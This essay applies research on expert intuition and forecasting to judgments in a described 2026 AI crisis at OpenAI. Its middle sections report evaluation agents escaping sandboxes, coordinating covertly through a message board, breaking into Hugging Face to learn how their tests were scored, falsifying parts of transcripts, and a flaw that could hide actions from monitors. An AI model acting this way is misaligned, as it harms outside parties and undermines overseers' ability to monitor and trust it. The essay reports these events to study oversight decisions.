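# Which Judgments in an AI Crisis Can Be Left to Expert Intuition

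## What makes an expert's intuition trustworthy?

Expert intuition is an experienced person's ability to judge a situation immediately by recognising a pattern, without deliberate reasoning. Chess masters, firefighters, nurses and physicians all use it, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how far to trust it. This debate is relevant to AI crises, periods in which an AI developer or a government must make high-stakes decisions about an AI system within hours to weeks. Each decision depends on several component judgments, such as whether a training run is healthy, what a test result means, or how a rival laboratory will respond. Decision-makers have little time to study each one, so they are likely to rely on experienced colleagues' intuitions, some of which deserve much more trust than others.

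### Intuition as recognition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) traces the favourable view of experts to research on chess. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot found that grand masters quickly saw the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master has 50,000 to 100,000 recognisable patterns in memory. A memory test described in *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) supports this account. After a glance at a board, masters can reconstruct a position from a real game better than novices can, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

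Simon drew a general definition of intuition from such work. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992. On this account, a physician who senses that a patient is ill is recognizing cues, just as anyone does when they notice that a friend looks tired.

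Gary Klein and his colleagues found the same process in commanders of firefighting companies. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to narrow each decision to two and compare them. They recognised the kind of fire they faced, which brought a plausible action to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed to work, they did it. If it had a flaw, they adjusted it, and they turned to the next most plausible action only when they could not easily fix the flaw. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

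The course notes *Expertise* reproduce one of his cases, in which a lieutenant took a hose crew into a one-storey house to put out what looked like a simple kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have had. The lieutenant could not explain this, felt uneasy about being in the house and ordered everyone out. The floor where they had been standing then collapsed into a fire below. Presumably his cue was that the fire did not respond to water the way he knew a kitchen fire should.

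Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, and the researchers who ran it turned them into a course for new staff. So the nurses' intuition relied on cues that other people could check and learn.

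The unfavourable view of experts comes from equally solid research. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, most of them clinicians, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl thought this was partly because the clinicians discussed the individual case and ignored the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in cases of that class.

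### The two conditions

Kahneman, like Meehl, came to the subject as a skeptic of expert judgment. As a young man in the Israel Defense Forces, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew each of them and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible predictive value. He still felt that he knew the candidates, and he named this feeling the illusion of validity. When he and Klein set out to compare their positions, they expected to disagree on many issues, but they found that they agreed about when to trust intuition and differed mostly in attitude.

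Both hold that skilled intuition needs two things. First, the environment must contain valid cues. A cue is something observable that an expert uses to judge what is hidden or still to come. In a high-validity environment, cues have stable relationships with later events or with the results of possible actions. Second, the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, which takes prolonged practice and rapid, unambiguous feedback on whether earlier judgments were right.

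A building that is about to collapse very probably gives some sign beforehand, and so does an infant who is about to fall ill. But a trader has almost no signs to recognise in the price of an individual stock, however long the career. If public information could predict the price, traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same class. The second condition, a chance to learn the signs, can also fail on its own. Fires in tall buildings follow physical regularities, but firefighters who enter a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its supports have had no chance to learn the regularities that matter there.

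The amount of practice needed varies widely. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples, whereas a common estimate for becoming a chess master is 10,000 hours. Larrick and Feiler note that some players have reached grandmaster level in about 3,000 hours, and that people stop improving when their work no longer challenges them. A physician who sees elementary cases for 10,000 hours becomes very good at those cases, but not necessarily at harder ones.

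An environment can be highly valid even when its outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but poker is still a high-validity game because the cards and the betting carry information about which bets are favourable, and players can get better at finding those bets. Kahneman and Klein also describe warfare as highly valid but uncertain. In such environments, a single outcome, good or bad, is weak evidence of a judge's skill. Skill has to be assessed over many comparable cases, which is difficult in fields where such cases are rare.

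The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment wicked when its feedback is missing or misleading, so that experience teaches wrong intuitions. This differs from a low-validity environment, where the cues are weak and the judge has little to learn from them. Hogarth's example of a wicked environment, borrowed from Lewis Thomas, is the ward of an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected many of them himself. Each time a patient fell ill as he had predicted, he trusted his intuition more, and more practice would only have increased his confidence.

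Later work describes wickedness as a mismatch between the setting where people learn and the setting where they apply what they learned. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, applies this idea to accidents. He cites Anatoly Dyatlov, who asked the International Atomic Energy Agency after the Chernobyl disaster how the operators could have compensated for design errors they did not know about. In Brooker's reading, even operators who applied their experience flawlessly would have drawn wrong conclusions about the reactor, because nothing in that experience reflected the design errors. He adds that in computer security, an attacker deliberately tries to make the environment wicked.

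### Why confidence is a poor guide

Experts can't identify their trustworthy intuitions by feel alone, because an intuition without skill behind it feels the same as a skilled one. Suppose a bat and ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, most people think at once of 10 cents. The answer is 5 cents, as simple arithmetic shows, yet Kahneman and Klein report error rates from about 50% at the most selective American universities to 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Often people have answered an easier question in place of the hard one. For example, people who hear that a student read fluently at age four tend to predict college grades as impressive as the early reading, although the two are only loosely related.

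Confidence tends to depend on how coherent the information is, and much less on how good it is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make people very sure. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the judge is right, is poor for many kinds of judgment. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who are 90% confident of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Some professions do better. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually resist requests for judgments outside their competence, and Kahneman and Klein connect this with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. The people whose confidence is somewhat informative therefore tend to be those who already meet the two conditions. For everyone else, it is safer to set confidence aside and examine the environment and the judge's history in it.

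### Fractionated expertise

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that the two research traditions, one admiring of experts and one sceptical of them, were each correct but incomplete. He reviewed the evidence and sorted occupations by how well their experienced members performed.

| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
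| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau found that the features that mattered included predictable outcomes, ample experience, good feedback, and whether the thing being judged stays the same during the judgment, as soil does but a market or a patient's state of mind does not. He also contrasted decisions about things with decisions about behaviour, and repetitive tasks with unique ones. Prestige and length of training do not separate the top row from the middle one.

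The bottom row matters most for a crisis. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for real skill in some tasks of a profession and none in others, and they believe it is the rule. In an example Shanteau gave them in private correspondence, auditors are skilled with hard data such as accounts receivable but may do much less well with soft data such as signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced. Observers have trouble seeing where the skill ends, and the analyst is unlikely to notice either, because both judgments draw on the same knowledge of the firm and good feedback on the first makes the analyst more confident in the second.

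Larrick and Feiler also count the lack of transfer between domains among the main findings of research on expertise, and *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) argues for assessing experts by the specific tasks they perform instead of by general characteristics. In an AI crisis, this means assessing an expert's intuition separately for each part of a decision. A senior researcher may have watched hundreds of training runs but never dealt with a hostile government, so asking whether they "have good judgment" conflates two different skills.

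### The lens model

Psychologists have a way of putting numbers on these differences. Egon Brunswik's lens model, from the 1950s, treats a judgment and the outcome it concerns as two separate functions of the same cues. Suppose a nurse rates many infants for risk of infection, and a researcher records several cues for each infant along with who later fell ill. The researcher fits one linear equation that predicts the nurse's ratings from the cues, and a second that predicts the actual outcomes from the same cues. Comparing the two equations gives the lens model equation:

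accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between judgments and outcomes, not the percentage of correct answers. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 means no correlation. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two linear equations, and it measures how closely the judge's use of the cues matches the best linear use of them. Re is the predictability of the environment, meaning how well the best linear combination of the cues predicts the outcome. Rs is the judge's consistency, meaning how closely the judgments follow the judge's own rule. C, in the last part of the equation, is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the judge makes good use of information the researcher left out, or combines cues in a useful non-linear way.

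Two hypothetical judges show how these factors combine when the residual is zero. The first works in a predictable environment (Re = 0.95), has learned its cues (G = 0.95) and applies them consistently (Rs = 0.90). Multiplying these values gives an accuracy of about 0.81. The second works in an environment with weak regularities (Re = 0.30), has partly misread them (G = 0.60) and is inconsistent from case to case (Rs = 0.70), which gives about 0.13. Squaring these figures shows that the first judge's judgments account for roughly 66% of the variation in outcomes, and the second's for under 2%. Even if G and Rs were perfect, the second judge's accuracy would rise only to 0.30, because accuracy cannot exceed Re when there is no residual.

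The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gathered such figures for 259 task environments from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments. Accuracy averaged 0.55, G 0.81, Re 0.79 and Rs 0.80. The published version (2008) used a somewhat different set of 249 environments from 86 papers and also described average accuracy as fairly high. These averages come largely from laboratory tasks with a few cues chosen by the experimenter, so they don't show how well anyone would do in a crisis.

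People tend to overlook the consistency component. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighted the scores, and tested both clinician and model on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. They used no extra information, but they applied each clinician's weighting the same way every time. Psychologists use the term "bootstrapping" for replacing a judge with a model of that judge. In the equation, this sets Rs to 1, which would raise the weaker judge above from 0.13 to 0.18 and the stronger one from 0.81 to 0.90. Across Karelaia and Hogarth's environments, the models would have averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people.

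### When formulas do better

The largest comparison of clinicians with formulas that Kahneman and Klein cite is a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues (2000) of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the clinician was more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Even a tie somewhat favors the formula, because it is usually cheaper and faster. But Kahneman and Klein reject the common conclusion that experts are inept. The tasks were mostly noisy or highly complex, the formulas were often wrong too, and no study showed that clinicians had missed a strong cue that the formula had identified.

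Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas clearly outperform people when validity is either very low or very high. When validity is very low, people fail to detect weak regularities and cannot apply them consistently. Their example is loan approval, which formulas have largely taken over because few borrowers default and the signs are faint. When validity is very high, as with the automatic trains at airports, almost every judgment is right and the remaining errors come from lapses of attention. Between these extremes, a skilled person can perform about as well as a formula.

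Building a formula also has requirements, which will be hard to meet in an AI crisis. The builders need confidence in their list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and some assurance that the formula will not soon be out of date. A judgment can therefore be unsuited to both methods, because the situation is too irregular for intuition and there are too few similar cases to build a formula.

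### Doubts about the conditions

Some evidence suggests that people can fail to learn even when the environment looks favourable. The course notes *Expertise* report a 1991 experiment in which 72 MBA students played 20 rounds of a bidding game and saw the result of each offer immediately. In the usual form of the game, a company is worth between $0 and $100 to its owner and 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer that covers it. An offer of $60 therefore buys only companies worth $60 or less to their owners. On average, these are worth $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer. Every positive offer loses money on average, so the best offer is nothing, but only 5 students worked this out.

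The conditions for developing expertise do not seem to have been fully met in this experiment, although the notes treat it as a case in which they were met and expertise still did not develop. Twenty rounds is hardly prolonged practice, and the feedback was quick but unclear, because about a third of purchases in such a game turn a profit. The students' failure does show how important it is that feedback be unequivocal, as the second condition requires.

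Karelaia and Hogarth found that accuracy improved by 0.18 on average in studies where people could learn over repeated trials, but they found no evidence that telling people the outcome of each judgment contributed to this. Explaining how the cues relate to the outcome did help. The experiments were short, with about 100 trials on average, and years on a hospital ward or a fireground may work differently. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that people learn what produces results just by seeing many of them.

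The same data only partly support the first condition. Over all the environments, predictability had almost no correlation with either G or Rs. People in noisy tasks used the cues about as well as people in predictable ones, and were less accurate mainly because noise limited how accurate they could be. But in the 45 field environments with the relevant figures, judges were more consistent where the environment was more predictable, with a correlation of 0.52. That fits Kahneman and Klein better, and field studies are closer to the situations they had in mind. Judges with prior expertise were more consistent once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks, but they were not detectably more accurate.

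All these averages call for some caution. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, objected that earlier reviews had not properly corrected for flaws in study design such as measurement error, which may have distorted their estimates of how much results vary and why. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, made such corrections and still found that models outperformed judges. The advantage was larger in studies that had an objective criterion for a correct decision.

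Kahneman and Klein also acknowledge that it is not always easy to tell in advance how valid an environment is. When Philip Tetlock began studying political forecasting, the outcome was not obvious, and it took about fifteen years of scored predictions to settle it.

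## What judgments does an AI crisis call for?

Between June and October 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to stop a test, whether its own models had broken into another company, when to halt and restart training, and whether to release new models. Few AI crises have left so much on the public record. An expert may be skilled at one part of such a decision and unskilled at another, so it helps to break the episode into the separate questions that somebody had to answer.

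### The break-in and the pauses

The break-in began during an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do. ExploitGym measures whether AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to have no internet access, and switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents got out through an internal service that supplied their software. They also used the service as a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

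Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organization Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

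OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Another alert on July 5 led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

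Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI linked its own models to the breach on July 20, while investigating a new alert from July 19, and announced the link on July 21. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the attack.

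OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for the results of its actions) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a separate problem: Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the break-in, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold beyond the two weeks and restarted it on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model in September.

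Later that month a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

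METR's investigators looked mostly at July 7 to 13 and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The account of what people at OpenAI knew and decided therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### The component judgments

The table lists the judgments behind these decisions. "Documented" means OpenAI has stated the judgment publicly. "Inferred" means the decision depended on the judgment, but OpenAI has not stated it in its published accounts.

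| Component judgment | When it arose | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Is the run healthy? | June 27, after the alert | Documented: on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Their reasons are inferred. |
| Who is responsible for the breach? | July 19–20 | Documented |
| Will the fix work? | Before the restarts of July 7, August 28 and October 1 | Inferred for July 7. Documented for the later restarts, which OpenAI tied to new safeguards. |
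| What can the model do? | August 7 and September 1, for Astra | Documented |
| What does the test result show? | Release of Astra; shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Documented for Astra, inferred for GPT-6.1 Astra |
| How will the model behave next? | Every restart and release | Documented for Astra's release, otherwise mostly inferred |
| Will rivals also slow down? | Both pauses and the shelved release | Inferred |
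| What will governments do? | Public disclosures, pauses and releases | Inferred |

An inferred judgment may be one that nobody made, and a decision can go wrong because the people making it never asked a question it depended on. OpenAI says that before the July 7 restart, the people leading the response did not know about the message board or grasp how much the agents were communicating. They presumably judged whether the repairs would keep agents from regaining administrator control, but they could hardly have judged whether agents would build another message board, which they did on July 8.

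Astra's release shows how several judgments can rest on one result. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had also taken part in the break-in, tried to do so in 56% of tests without production safeguards. Astra never did. OpenAI cited this as evidence that Astra was better aligned, meaning more likely to behave as intended. That conclusion requires one judgment about what the test measured and another about what Astra would do outside it. On September 22, after the release, OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's safety documentation saying that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, with new results for the model.

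There is much less evidence on rivals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the company's new security standards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from other developers will soon have comparable abilities. Neither post estimates whether those developers would also pause. OpenAI's leaders presumably thought about this, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind, but they may have decided to pause whatever rivals did.

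OpenAI's leaders had good reason to consider how government officials would respond, but what they expected is unknown. A White House official told Axios, for *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. The second pause came shortly after news that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*.

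### Five questions for any component judgment

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, valid cues and a chance to learn them, are easier to apply as five narrower questions:

1. Are there stable cues? The signs an expert relies on should mean the same thing now as they did when the expert learned them.
2. How many comparable cases has the judge seen? Years in the profession count for little if few of them involved this kind of judgment.
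3. How soon does the answer arrive? People learn little from an answer that comes months later, when they have forgotten what they relied on.
4. Is the answer truthful and complete? An apparent success may be a failure that nobody has noticed yet.
5. Does acting on the judgment hide or change the answer? Hogarth's typhoid doctor, who infected the patients he examined, is an extreme case.

Two judgments from the episode differ greatly in how far they can be left to expert intuition. One is whether OpenAI's agents were responsible for the breach, and the other is whether its models would stay within their limits once training restarted in August.

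**Responsibility for the breach.** The cues were good. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face's own investigation had already led it to replace two of those credentials, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Matches like these link an intruder to a break-in whether the intruder is a person or a program. Experienced security staff have usually investigated many intrusions, but OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. That may be why it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a possible victim, not a possible culprit.

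The answer came about a day after the alert, so an investigator whose first guess was wrong would soon have found out. It came from another company with its own records, which made it more reliable than an answer based on the agents' transcripts alone. METR's investigators found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Acting on the judgment had little effect on the answer or the evidence for it, because shutting down the evaluation could not change who had broken in, and OpenAI preserved the agents' files before removing them.

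**Behavior after the restart.** Here the cues had changed. OpenAI has written that earlier models would stop when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, whereas another persistent model often kept trying and looked for ways around them. A researcher who had spent years watching models give up would have learned to expect the wrong behavior from such a model. OpenAI found a possible new cue when it reviewed old training records after the break-in. During one of the runs that produced the research model, agents had probed the systems around them more and more often. But the reviewers knew what to look for, and such a trend is harder to notice during a run.

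There were also few comparable cases. The closest was the restart on July 7, which involved different safeguards. It shows how long it can take to learn whether such a decision was right. Agents regained access to the internet within a day, but the alert that exposed them didn't come until July 19. METR acknowledges that a full investigation into why such an incident happened could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then, the company may have had to make several more decisions of the same kind.

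Even a run with no alerts would not have shown that the models behaved well, since the monitors could have missed something. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on the July evaluations. In October, METR and Redwood reported a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

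Finally, whatever OpenAI did would affect what it could learn. If it kept the run on hold, it would never see how the models would have behaved. If it restarted the run behind stronger barriers and nothing happened, it might not know whether the models had behaved well or the barriers had stopped them. Under its new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is sensible when the danger is serious, but it means that they will rarely see how a paused run would have turned out. Similarly, if OpenAI never releases GPT-6.1 Astra, it won't find out what the model would have done in public use.

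### What to compare accuracy with

The five questions show where to expect skill, but only a record of past judgments can confirm it. A percentage of correct answers means little without a comparison. If only one security alert in 100 is serious, a person who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time, more often than a responder who correctly classified 95% of alerts as serious or harmless.

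A naive rule of this kind is the simplest comparison. For forecasts, the usual rule is "no change". Before the break-in, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Someone asked which tasks the next model will solve could predict, with no knowledge of AI, that it will fail those 198 and solve the other 700. An expert who makes the same forecast shows skill only by doing better than this. One way to express the difference is the share of the rule's errors that the expert avoids:

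skill = (expert's accuracy − rule's accuracy) / (1 − rule's accuracy)

If the rule is right 90% of the time and the expert 95%, the expert makes half as many errors as the rule, and skill is 0.5. The responder above has a skill of −4, because the responder makes five errors in 100 alerts, while dismissing every alert would produce one.

Comparing veterans with novices is a better way to find out whether experience helps. If a new employee with a short checklist sorts alerts as well as a ten-year veteran, the alerts may be easy. Both need to sort the same alerts, because veterans often get the hard ones and can look worse as a result.

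The third comparison is with a formula, which shows whether intuition is the best way to use the available information. As a very simple formula, a reviewer with time to inspect only a few runs could start with agents working on the 198 tasks that no model has solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other task. An experienced colleague's choices would have to catch more misconduct than this rule to justify relying on them. The pattern was noticed only afterward, so it would need testing on new evaluations before anyone used it as a standard.

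None of these comparisons reflects how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example above, the person who dismisses every alert has the best accuracy but misses every attack. Missing a break-in is usually much worse than pausing a harmless run, so a useful record has separate counts for the two kinds of error.

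## Can experts predict what a model will be able to do, or whether a fix will work?

A training run can go smoothly and still produce a model whose abilities surprise its developers. Developers often have to predict those abilities before anyone has tested them, for example when they decide how much security a model needs during training. They also predict whether a fix will work before anyone has tested it, as with the repairs OpenAI made before it restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, 2026.

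### Why regular loss does not give regular abilities

Loss is a number for how badly a model predicts text. It falls quite regularly as developers add training data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Researchers describe this with a formula called a scaling law, which commonly has this form:

loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other five values from smaller runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became.

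Loss is an average over a large sample of text, but a particular ability may depend on a small part of what the model has learned. Suppose an attack on a computer system takes ten steps, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. If training steadily raises that chance from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Someone looking only at completed attacks would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump.

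Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often tasks depart from a regular trend. Accuracy followed a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on 18 of them (39%). On some of the other 28, models got worse as their loss improved, or got better and then worse. Some tasks showed no trend or were too noisy to show one, and on others accuracy stayed flat and then jumped.

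A task may still be predictable if performance on it doesn't follow a straight line. A jump can follow an S-shaped curve, for example. But results from small models on the flat part of the curve give little sign of where the steep part begins. Scoring the steps of a task separately sometimes reveals progress earlier, though Lourie and colleagues cite other work in which the jumps remained.

The trends also depended on seemingly minor choices, such as which common sample of text researchers used to compare models trained on different collections. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama collection improved sooner than models trained on the C4 collection when the sample came from C4, but the order reversed when the sample was programming code.

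Differences in experimental setup mattered too. Two research groups used ten of the same tasks, and their results showed different trends on at least three of them. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other details. So a researcher who has learned how falling loss relates to reasoning ability in one laboratory may find a different relationship in another. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from only two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may remove some of the irregularity.

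### Formulas that predict better

The same three researchers and two colleagues later built a more accurate predictor called NeuNeu, a small neural network that learns from past training runs how accuracy tends to develop (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*). It uses the accuracies that the model being trained has reached so far and that model's separate results on 256,000 pieces of text, rather than one average loss. Given data from the first 20% of a run, NeuNeu predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A conventional formula based on average loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss.

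The average doesn't show how much NeuNeu's error varied between tasks. A naive rule is to predict that every model's accuracy on a task will match the average from past runs. On HellaSwag, where models choose a plausible continuation of a passage, NeuNeu's error was 0.5 points and the rule's was 6.6. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, NeuNeu's error was 5.3 points, only about a quarter lower than the rule's 7.0. NeuNeu was also right 76.6% of the time about which of several ways to train a model would end with the better result.

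These tests used open models with up to 12 billion parameters and mostly multiple-choice questions. Answering such questions is very different from breaking into a company's systems, as an agent might. NeuNeu also can only make predictions after the first part of a training run, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to start one.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a question closer to the one a safety team faces, which is how high a model can score after developers finish refining it, given the computing power used in the main phase of training. The paper uses results from several thousand models to estimate, for each amount of computing power, the score that 98% of models would not exceed. On four of six benchmarks, when this limit was estimated from one period's models, the share of the next period's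 models that fell under it was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In difficult mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old limit.

This is useful for routine planning, but less so for a model that differs greatly from earlier ones. The researchers compared periods only over the range of computing power that both covered, so those comparisons did not test predictions for larger training runs. They also warn that a new training method or type of model could raise the limit. A developer worried about a danger threshold is often using more computing power than before or a new method.

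People watching training runs may also miss such regularities because they have tried too few training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that even very small models follow a scaling law for loss, but only when researchers search thoroughly for the best settings. With 4 combinations of settings at each model size, no law was visible. With 16 it was still too faint to estimate, and it was accurate only with 256. A researcher who had tried a dozen combinations could reasonably have concluded that there was no pattern.

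### The record of expert forecasts

Experts have also made forecasts that researchers can check against later results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025. The panel included AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has since scored 33%.

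The size of this error is uncertain because the benchmark's problems change over time. GPT-5.2 achieved its score on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that scores on later sets may be lower. A reader commented below the post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the four best earlier models solved one each. Those four had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added just two to the problems that some model could solve. Still, the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, so bad luck with one small set is a less likely explanation.

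Experts made a similar error about biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) examines forecasts of how language models might affect the risk of an epidemic. Most of the 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters in the main results did not expect an AI model to match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

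AI fell short of expert forecasts in one laboratory trial, so assuming that it will always exceed them is not a reliable way to correct for these errors. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in mid-2025 to test whether language models could help novices complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned 153 people to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives the median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three tasks.

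| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst forecasts, even though they knew the laboratory work best. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for beginners, since they overestimated how well even the group without language models would do. With only 17 virologists, it is uncertain how much worse their forecasts were, but the ranking of the groups stayed the same in most of the researchers' checks. This looks like fractionated expertise, since the virologists' skill at the work did not extend to predicting how well other people would do it.

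A danger threshold usually concerns what people or models could do in the world, so predicting whether a model will cross it requires forecasting both how well the model will score and how much practical difference that score makes. Experts have underestimated scores and, in this trial, overestimated their practical effect. These errors could cancel out, but not reliably.

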